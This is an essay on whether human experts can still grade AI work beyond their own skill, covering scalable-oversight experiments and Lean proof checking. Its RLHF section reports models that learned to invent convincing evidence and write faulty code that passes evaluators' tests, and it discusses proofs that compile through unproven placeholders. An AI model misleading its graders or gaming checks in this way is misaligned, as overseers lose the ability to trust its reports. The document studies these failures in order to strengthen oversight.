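| Opinions | 43 elite debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation | Bonus per conversation, and prizes | 9.7 points | About 14 points |
| EuroExec | The questions' own authors | Unknown | No, fixed stipend | 92.4% | 56.9% |

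### Can experts grade a model that beats them?

Experts can often still grade the work of models that have overtaken them, because checking an answer may take much less skill than producing it. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check.

On HealthBench, a less obvious example, o3 outscored the physicians but missed 40% of the available points under criteria written by physicians. Doctors may not think of everything while writing a reply, but they can list in advance what a good one should contain.

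In virology, too, Anthropic asked specialists to work with Claude Mythos 5.1, whose VCT score is more than twice the virologists' average. They found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. The model readily revised its overoptimistic plans when challenged, but the users who caught the errors were mostly those who knew how to challenge it. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against a crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', but the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

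Graders can also work together. In the protocol test, the consensus of the 19 scientists scored 12 points higher than the median scientist. A panel with more time may still be able to grade the work of a model that beats the typical expert.

The inference from "the model beats the experts" to "the experts can't grade it" does hold when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again and compare. Suppose a virologist who gets 22% of VCT questions right grades a model that gets 58% right. To keep the calculation simple, suppose also that their successes are independent and that their wrong answers never match. The virologist passes the model's answer only if both are right, which happens on 0.22 × 0.58, or about 13%, of the questions. The virologist rejects the other 87%, and the share of these rejections that are deserved is

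0.42 / 0.87 = 48%

This grader catches every wrong answer but passes only 22% of the right ones, which is far too few to be useful. A rejection carries very little information, since 42% of the model's answers are wrong anyway. Real graders should do better, because people and models tend to succeed on the same easy questions and because a virologist may recognise a good explanation they wouldn't have come up with.

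Experts who outperform models don't necessarily grade answers reliably. EuroExec's experts outperformed the models, but they agreed on which of two answers was better only about two thirds of the time.

### Chess, and fields without a contest

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines someone in 1970 who wants to measure progress in chess programs. Grandmasters could have graded each move, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs roughly in order of strength. By the late 1990s the method would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters prefer aren't always the ones that win. A decade later every leading engine was better than the best humans, and human grades would have been meaningless.

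Chess avoids this problem because game results rank the engines. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An engine rated 800 points above the human champion should score 99% against that champion, and one rated 1,200 points above should score 99.9%. The champion would lose almost every game to both and would need hundreds of games to tell them apart. But if the engines play each other, the stronger one should score 91%, and a few dozen games make the difference plain. Repeating this with each new engine extends the scale far beyond human ability, even if nobody understands the moves.

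The rules of chess make clear who won a game, but when Elo ratings are based on graders' preferences, the result depends on the graders' judgment. If graders can no longer tell which of two models wrote the better legal memo, the models' ratings will converge even if one is much better at legal work.

Manheim argues that most fields lack an equivalent of the chess result, so AI systems could become far better than the best humans without anyone being able to measure it. One of his examples is a model that detects cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see it. The test would count this as a false alarm, so the improvement would lower the model's score. A visible tumour might develop a year later and show that the model was right, but only if someone went back to check. The problem is worse with treatment, because if a model recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient,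 they will reject the advice and nobody will learn whether it was better.

The argument is convincing about these cases but probably too pessimistic about others. When GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the answer keys of physics benchmarks, specialists who looked again often found that the model was right. They could follow a derivation they hadn't produced themselves, but doctors have nothing comparable to follow when a model detects a tumour that no human can see.

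Contests are also possible in more fields than Manheim's examples suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one in charity fundraising, where nobody had to judge which arguments were good. The same approach could work wherever results come reasonably soon and researchers can randomly assign people to a human or a model. It is hardest to apply to the rejected treatment, because a trial would have to give some patients a drug their own doctors think is a mistake.

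## Can people check work they could not have produced?

Checking is often easier than producing because a single fault is enough to reject the work. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from 0 to 39, but anyone who can multiply can refute it with n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41.

Marro and colleagues call such evidence a "witness". It proves an answer wrong, and a person can verify it by reading only a small part of the answer. It might be a counterexample, a test case that a program fails, or a line of a proof that doesn't follow from the line before. A reader who could never certify a 50-page proof can often still judge one disputed step. But an answer may still be wrong even if nobody has found a witness yet.

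Omissions are hard to notice because there is no faulty passage to read. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without it, readers can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and published the ones that worked. No system flagged the deletion. An omission is easy to confirm once someone points it out, since a reader can search the paper for the missing statement. Finding it is harder, because the reader has to know what a sound paper would contain. Litvak didn't test human reviewers on the same papers.

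Misleading framing is also hard to check piece by piece. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had a model split tasks into smaller questions and people answer some of them. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories but not at all on judging whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive. The model had split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so the human raters were never asked about deception. A business plan can fail in a similar way if each assumption is reasonable but they can't all be true.

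### What people catch without help

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that reviewers may miss more errors in AI-written research than in human research. The errors may not resemble the ones reviewers are used to, and the volume of work may force them to hurry. Training could make this worse if developers reward a model for work that human judges approve of, because the model may learn to make its work look right whether or not it is.

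The best-known test of that effect comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of. During training, a second model, called a reward model, usually scores the outputs by predicting how people would judge them. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

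After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their wrong answers much more often. The approval rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in the programming task. In the first version, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so a drop in effort doesn't explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

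Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They inspected its code and found that the training process had cut the passages short. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it couldn't recognise a right answer. In those cases, training could improve only how well the model argued. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the reading task with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had told them that the information was deliberately limited to imitate human judges who lack the time to read everything.

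This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, although Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. It doesn't affect the finding that people approved most of the wrong answers from models that had learned to argue well. But the evaluators had only three minutes for a passage that would take about 15 minutes to read, so they could only skim it.

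A newer study, *EduPanel* (2026), measures two rates that a forecast needs: how often experts catch errors and how often they accept correct work. The researchers planted errors in ratings of teaching videos made by three AI agents, then asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which fits the idea that people find it harder to notice what is missing. At these rates, if 5% of the AI's ratings were wrong, only about one in five objections would be justified.

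If being able to grade means catching at least 80% of errors while passing at least 90% of sound work, these experts already fall short, even on a task that needs no superhuman ability. One reason may be that good teaching is partly a matter of opinion. The experts also seldom acted on the errors they noticed. They changed 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

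People who can't judge an answer's substance may judge it by its appearance instead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. The study was small and came from a single institution. Its evaluators also reported being overwhelmed by the amount of checking, which is when a busy reviewer would be most tempted to take shortcuts.

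### What help from AI adds

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code so that people would only have to judge its criticisms. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used the same division of labour on published AI research that Epoch AI later used in its review of FrontierMath. An AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). The checker and the humans also largely agreed on which confirmed mistakes were substantive (kappa of about 0.66). But in a separate test, the checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, it missed about 175 more in the 60 papers. People can judge specific allegations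 quite efficiently, but the mistakes they catch this way depend on what the checker finds.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check only the sentences an AI was unsure about. Across all 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's replies, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, the majority view of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving people search results and quotations from sources raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and explanation, they relied on the AI too much.

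The benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice. Search results and quotations stopped helping, and assistance that included the AI's opinion made the raters less accurate. An experiment with new raters could therefore overstate how long AI assistance will delay the point at which experts can no longer grade AI work.

Xu and colleagues, including one of the same researchers, tried this approach on a wider range of tasks and gained almost nothing. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority answer from several lay raters was correct on 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for when to trust people would have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The actual gain was 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. For the questions it was least confident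 about, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Specialists might do better, especially on the science questions.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further studies in which structured help gave people no overall advantage over simply consulting a model. Assistance seems to work best when the AI's confidence matches its accuracy and people see evidence rather than a recommendation.

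Another approach is to have people judge criticism of the work instead of the work itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, first tried this with 32 graduates and no AI. On school mathematics, people who answered alone were right 66% of the time. People who compared two such answers were right 82.5% of the time, and those who also saw two critiques of the answers were right 91% of the time. Much of the improvement came from the extra labour. A majority vote among five people working separately, which takes about as much total effort as the arrangement with critiques, was right 82% of the time. Judging critiques also took about as long as solving the problem, at roughly 15 minutes per question.

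They then gave the same people answers from an AI that was better at the task. On harder mathematics, people alone scored 44% and the AI scored 63%. People who compared two of the AI's answers scored 69%. Adding the AI's critiques of those answers raised the score to 70%, and adding another layer of critiques lowered it to 66%. With 64 questions, the last two changes amount to one question and three questions, so there is little sign that the critiques helped.

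### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, step by step

Marro and colleagues built a whole benchmark on the idea that people should judge only specific allegations. They call it Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, and it has no answer key. An answer counts as correct if no rival model can produce convincing evidence against it. Each round involves two models:

1. The author model writes a question and its own answer.
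2. The answering model may challenge the author's answer, or argue that the question is ambiguous or contradictory. If the challenge succeeds, the question is out.
3. The answering model gives its own answer, or loses the round if it can't.
4. The author either accepts that answer, which gives the answering model the win, or writes a critique with evidence of a specific error or gap.
5. The two models can debate the critique for up to five turns each, and then the six models not involved in the round vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands.
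6. If the six disagree, a person rules on the critique without having to certify the whole answer. If the person can't decide, the round doesn't count.

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, for a total of 352. Every model tried all the other models' questions, and 1,897 of the 2,464 attempts counted. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They made 186 rulings, including those from trial runs, in about 90 person-hours, or about half an hour per ruling.

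In one dispute, an answer confused two ways of measuring the size of a mathematical operator. The author model pointed this out and the answering model conceded. Five judges upheld the critique, but GPT-3.5 voted against it even though its written explanation called the critique valid. A person therefore had to settle the dispute.

To turn the results into scores, Marro and colleagues use the formula

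Pr(win) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Pr(win) is the probability that the answering model wins the round, and β is that model's strength. The author's strength, α, is higher if its questions tend to defeat other models, which also requires it to notice their errors. δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. σ converts the difference between β and α + δ into a probability. If the two are equal, the answering model wins half the time. If β is larger by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if β is larger by 2, 88%. Each question's difficulty is estimated from which models fail it, so nobody has to label questions as easy or hard.

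### Does the protocol work?

The models' β scores have rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with their results in three mathematics competitions. Four of the eight models score above 80% in all three competitions, and the other four score below 30%. A method that separated those two groups but ordered the models within each at random would have an expected correlation of 0.76, only slightly below the observed values.

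A result that matters more for forecasting came when Marro and colleagues had each model replace the human judges. Even GPT-3.5, which wrote a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, mostly agreed with the people, and the ranking of answering models never changed by more than one swap between neighbours. The researchers conclude that a judge can be much weaker than the models it judges. If this also holds for people, they could still grade models much more capable than they are.

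The stable ranking is weak evidence that people can check work they could not have produced. The six model judges settled nearly every dispute, and only 44 disputed answers reached a person, about 2% of the rounds that counted. Deciding those 44 by coin toss would have left about 99% of the results unchanged.

Agreement on individual verdicts is more informative, but the task was easier than it looks. Model judges were told that a concession by the answering model confirms the critique, so when that model conceded, a judge could reach the right verdict from the debate without reading any of the mathematics. The human judges were also allowed to use language models, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of the models' verdicts.

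Weak models may also be a poor substitute for outclassed people. GPT-3.5 was trained on much the same kind of text as its successors and doesn't tire, while a person has different knowledge and blind spots. A person could decide every dispute in the comparison, so the experiment can't show what happens when people can't understand the allegation itself. It also covered only mathematics, where errors often have a definite location. A bad legal strategy or research plan may have no single false step.

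Even in mathematics, an answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Authors accepted 1,201 answers without objection, and nobody else examined those answers before they were counted as wins. When the model judges were unanimous, they almost always sided with the critic, upholding 566 critiques and rejecting 10. The final tallies imply that people, who judged the split cases, upheld about 27 critiques and rejected about 15. The split cases were presumably harder, but an expert review of some unanimous ones would show whether the models upheld critiques too readily.

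### When two expert models must agree

Disputes would be easier to judge if the models could resolve some of them first. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with debate, in which two models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In the collaborative approach, two expert models look for the point causing their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. After up to five turns, the judge reads the discussion and decides.

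The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. The judges were small AI models that scored about 20% without help. They averaged 49.2% after debates and 62.1% after the cooperative discussions, and scored 57.0% when the two experts gave separate advice.

The judge contributed very little to this result. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge's accuracy was therefore almost the same as the experts' joint accuracy. Jiang and colleagues consider it a strength that the result depends so little on the judge, and it may be one if the goal is to get the right answer. But it is worrying if the judge is meant to model human oversight, because a judge who accepts whatever the experts agree on isn't checking their work.

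The better expert in each pair, working alone, was right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the judge after a discussion. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer 64% of the time and GPT-4o 36%, but judges who read their discussion scored only about 38%. Claude had evidently given up many correct answers. Across the whole experiment, more than a third of the questions ended with a wrong verdict, nearly always one that both experts endorsed. Jiang and colleagues call a shared wrong conclusion an "agreement trap".

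Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, probably because they could follow the arguments. So the better format for human experts may depend on how far the models' abilities exceed theirs. This study used no human judges and assumed that both experts were trying to find the truth.

### Errors that judges share

A unanimous vote is strong evidence only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of six judges is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, all six will be wrong about a yes-or-no question once in a million cases. But if a shared misconception leads all six to the wrong answer in 3% of cases, adding more judges who share it won't bring the rate of unanimous errors below 3%.

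Litvak's planted errors allow a rough test of how independent AI reviewers are. Take only the best system from each of the five developers, which caught 71, 60, 57, 42 and 30 of the 100 errors. If their misses were independent, the expected number that all five missed would be

100 × 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.70 = 2

Every system in the study, including these five, missed the same 7 errors. Litvak is right that combining systems helps a lot, since the pool found 22 more errors than the best single reviewer. But the systems' misses overlap far more than chance would produce, and the overlap is in one type of fault, omissions. Similar training may explain some of this, though omissions could simply be hard for any reader to notice.

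Sending people only the cases on which models disagree makes shared errors harder to discover. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a person sees a dispute only if the model judges split. If the author has the same misconception as the answering model, no dispute arises. Jiang and colleagues' experiment likewise began with questions on which the experts disagreed, so it excluded every case in which both had made the same mistake.

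Experts can check a random sample of the cases where all the models agree. If they find no errors in 100 such cases, the true error rate is probably below 3%, provided the experts would have noticed an error. Planting known errors in the sample would test that assumption and show when experts were starting to miss more errors.

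## What is left for experts when a computer checks the result?

A mechanical checker is an alternative to judges who share the same mistakes. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper that its author developed with AI, reports that several AI reviews missed gaps in two of its cases. The author then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to translate the paper into the proof-checking language Lean, which exposed the gaps within a day.

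Lean checks only whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. People still have to work out whether that statement matches what its author meant, whether the result is new, whether it matters, and what anyone can learn from it.

### How Lean certifies a proof

A Lean file states a theorem in a formal language, for example that a + b = b + a for all whole numbers a and b, and then gives a proof. The writer, human or AI, mostly uses high-level commands, such as one to argue by induction. Lean expands these into a proof with every step spelled out. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The kernel rejects anything that isn't a proof, so it doesn't matter if the commands are buggy or the writer was guessing.

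So readers don't have to trust the writer, or most of Lean. They do have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement.

The kernel can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof, assuming standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

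Lean has three standard axioms. A writer can add others, or insert a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result without proof, and the file will still compile. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs, all from one model on one benchmark, for relying on such a placeholder. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so this is easy to catch if somebody checks the list. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with code written to mislead. For these it recommends comparator, a tool that tests whether the theorem in the file is identical to a separately written statement.

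None of these precautions helps if the statement itself is wrong.

### When the theorem is not the one intended

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns whole-number powers above the second. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives this version of it, which Lean accepts as a well-formed statement:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

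Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The writer would discover this mistake, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A mistake that makes the statement weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the writer excluded zero but accidentally required n to be a multiple of 4, the statement would be true and fairly easy, since Fermat himself could prove that case. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of this weaker statement.

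The same asymmetry affects much larger results. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. According to Xena, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At an assumed pace of 50 lines an hour, an expert would need 112 hours to check these 5,600 lines just to confirm what the theorem says. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully, and considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that those definitions are right.

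That evidence guards against one kind of error. If a definition had left out one of the real groups, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if an entry on the list included groups that don't belong there, the theorem would only become easier to prove.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives some idea of how often experts miss such errors. People translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited them, and people checked the models' findings. Eleven of the 50 translations contained mistakes. With a sample of that size, the true rate for similar work could be about 13% to 35%. In seven more cases, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604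 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

These figures help estimate when experts will no longer be able to grade AI work in mathematics. When a proof is written in Lean, the computer checks the steps, but experts still have to find any flawed definitions, and a careful human review missed a flawed definition in about a fifth of the statements. Here the models found the flaws and people only had to judge specific allegations, a division of labour that also worked fairly well for errors in published papers.

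The person who wrote a theorem is probably the best judge of its intended meaning. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the corresponding phrase in the paper, so that the author can confirm the translation piece by piece without reading any Lean proofs. When the researchers ran it on one of their own earlier papers, it proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. This kind of check is harder for AI-written papers, because there may be no person who meant anything in particular by the theorem. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, which takes less work but brings back the risk that the judge and the writer misinterpret the theorem in the same way.

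Sometimes the Lean code and the paper prove different things. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) mentions an estimate that requires four additional derivatives in the paper and five in the Lean theorem cited for it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Xena reports that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Xena has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the translations were finished. Still, a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

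Experts may also have to recheck a statement when the definitions it relies on change. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) describes joining two large Lean libraries to prove a famous result that connects symmetry groups with number theory. The libraries kept changing, and someone had to judge whether each update preserved the meaning of the definitions. If nobody does this work, people build on definitions whose meaning is unchecked while everything still compiles, which Guu calls "semantic debt". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the formalisation of all mathematics but similarly worry that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

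### One day for 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He had found it with the company's model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, reading the Lean would take 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

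The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* records a separate check at the University of Waterloo, also finished on 21 November, in which a second kernel went through the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results the theorems depend on.

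All of this could happen in a day because experts had already done the hardest part of the human work. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had written up a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year and a half before anyone had a proof. Specialists in both Lean and number theory had since vetted Mathlib's version.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had calculated with it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced such a proof, which covers half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and gave the material to five outside experts. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were still checking that the proof's definitions were the ones physicists and mathematicians use (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum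 Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). They released the Lean proof about a week later (Lausson, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, 2026). The 1,147-page version in ordinary prose was not yet released.

In their last statement of the month, on 25 November, the experts explained what had delayed them. A computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as a test was a little too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so Douglas and colleagues had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. The kernel could not have caught this error, which is the dangerous kind described in the Fermat example.

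Because the committee was cautious, other mathematicians had to wait for material that only five people could see. They objected, and the committee eventually decided to release everything it held, marked as unassessed. Five leading experts will find the time for a result this important, but they can't find it for hundreds of papers.

Checking prose proofs takes a different kind of work. In the second First Proof round, specialists read every argument in full, and mathematicians credited the best model with "six or seven" of the ten problems. Lean would have given an exact count, but only after someone had written formal statements of all ten problems and confirmed that they matched the originals.

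| Work | Form | Who checked it | Time | Main task for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Volunteers and several programs | One day | Running the checks, since the statement already existed |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean and 1,147 pages of prose | Five outside experts | A few weeks | Deciding what the formal theorem had to say |
| OpenAI's 722 papers | Prose, with Lean code for 290 theorems | No systematic check | Unfinished after five weeks | Matching papers to code, and reading the rest |
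| First Proof, second round | 39 prose proofs | 30 specialists | A meeting of roughly two days | Reading whole arguments |

An individual expert may also lack the hardware to run the checks. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at them. His machine quickly ran out of memory, and he could not make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

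### Credit, importance and understanding

A theorem can be true, correctly stated and already known. The kernel has no record of who proved what, so someone who knows the field has to search the literature and decide how much of the work is new. Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof doesn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on. This is a judgment about the field's history, and fair-minded experts could disagree on it.

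Announcements can also overstate what a theorem proves. In September 2026 OpenAI said that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the claim was narrower in the published text. Readers needed no special ability to spot the overstatement once they had the theorem's statement, but an expert still has to judge how much the narrower result matters.

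Of the work left for experts, understanding the proof takes the longest. On 22 November, a day after the certification, Rubinstein posted the second draft of a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Lean had already established that the theorem was true, but anyone following the argument on paper had to take those thirteen hypotheses on trust.

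Padding accounted for some of the difficulty of reading the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 210 hours, which a determined person could manage in a few months of part-time work. They also wrote a 300,000-line edition meant to be easier to read. So the length of a first machine-written proof is a poor guide to how hard the idea behind it is.

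A longer-term worry is where future graders will come from. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, built from small results that physicists had worked out but never published. Each takes a leading researcher about a day. In a December 2026 article on AI in theoretical physics, the Chinese site Huxiu reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Young physicists have traditionally developed their judgment by doing long calculations, and Raju is not taking new doctoral students for now. If others do the same, fewer people in ten years will be able to tell whether a formal statement captures the physics, a decline that a forecast would miss if it assumed a fixed number of experts.

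### Is proof a social process?

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against the idea that programmers should prove their software correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. They said mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it, and used the theorem in other work where an error would have caused trouble, not because somebody has written down a formally valid derivation. They thought a computer-generated verification thousands of lines long couldn't earn the same trust, because nobody wants to read it.

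They added that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so getting from one to the other must involve a step that no formal method can certify.

The usual reply to the first argument is that nobody needs to read the long proof if people can audit the short program that checks it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* gives this reply and notes that a shared library of checked results lets new proofs build on old ones. The Riemann case strongly supports the reply. Mathematicians accepted 17 million lines that no one had read, and their confidence seems no weaker than if two referees had spent a year on a long paper. Human referees miss things, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

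The Riemann certification was itself a social process, as a defender of the 1979 paper could point out. Dozens of people repeated the computation, several wrote their own checkers, and the result depended on a statement that specialists had argued over in advance. But De Millo and colleagues had a different process in mind. The people involved in the certification were examining the tools and the statement, and most of them had no idea why the theorem was true.

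The second argument has lasted better. The Yang–Mills committee found a problem in the step from the informal idea to the formal statement, and the translators of the *Annals* theorems made mistakes at the same step. Guu similarly concludes from inside a Lean project that a community can only come to trust that definitions mean what they should, by relying on the judgment of its maintainers. But the amount there is to judge has changed since 1979. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites Kallel and El Louadi's finding that the statements a person must audit are a small fraction of the machine-checked proof.

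### 722 papers and their readers

Even a small fraction adds up. Suppose that an expert needs 20 hours to referee one research paper properly. OpenAI's 722 papers would then take

722 × 20 = 14,440 hours

or about seven years of full-time work for one person, with only one referee per paper. The 20 hours are an assumption, but not a wild one. If the 30 First Proof specialists each worked two eight-hour days, they spent about 12 hours per proof, and those proofs were at most 12 pages long. At that rate, the 722 papers would still take almost 9,000 hours.

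Lean reduces this by less than one might hope. About 252 of the papers have code that states the main theorem. If confirming that the statement is faithful takes three hours instead of 20, the total falls to

470 × 20 + 252 × 3 = 10,156 hours

which saves about 30%. If every paper had such code, the total would fall to 2,166 hours. The saving depends much more on how many papers come with complete Lean code than on how quickly people can check each statement. Halving the three hours to an hour and a half would save only another 378 hours on the current release.

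The total also doesn't reflect the difficulty of matching papers to readers, since an expert on one topic can't referee most of the others. Xena reports that three of the papers without Lean code have already been withdrawn because of a sign error. That is few out of more than 400, but people haven't read them all, and an error in an unread paper doesn't lead to a withdrawal. A good audit would therefore report how much its readers had checked. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which covers ten proofs that OpenAI released in August, argues that readers need to know which arguments the auditors reconstructed and which results they accepted from the literature.

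Extra papers are also coming from sources other than OpenAI. Huxiu reports that submissions in high-energy theoretical physics to the main preprint server rose by about 30% in a year, after never growing by more than 8% a year in the previous two decades.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as each of the previous two editions received.

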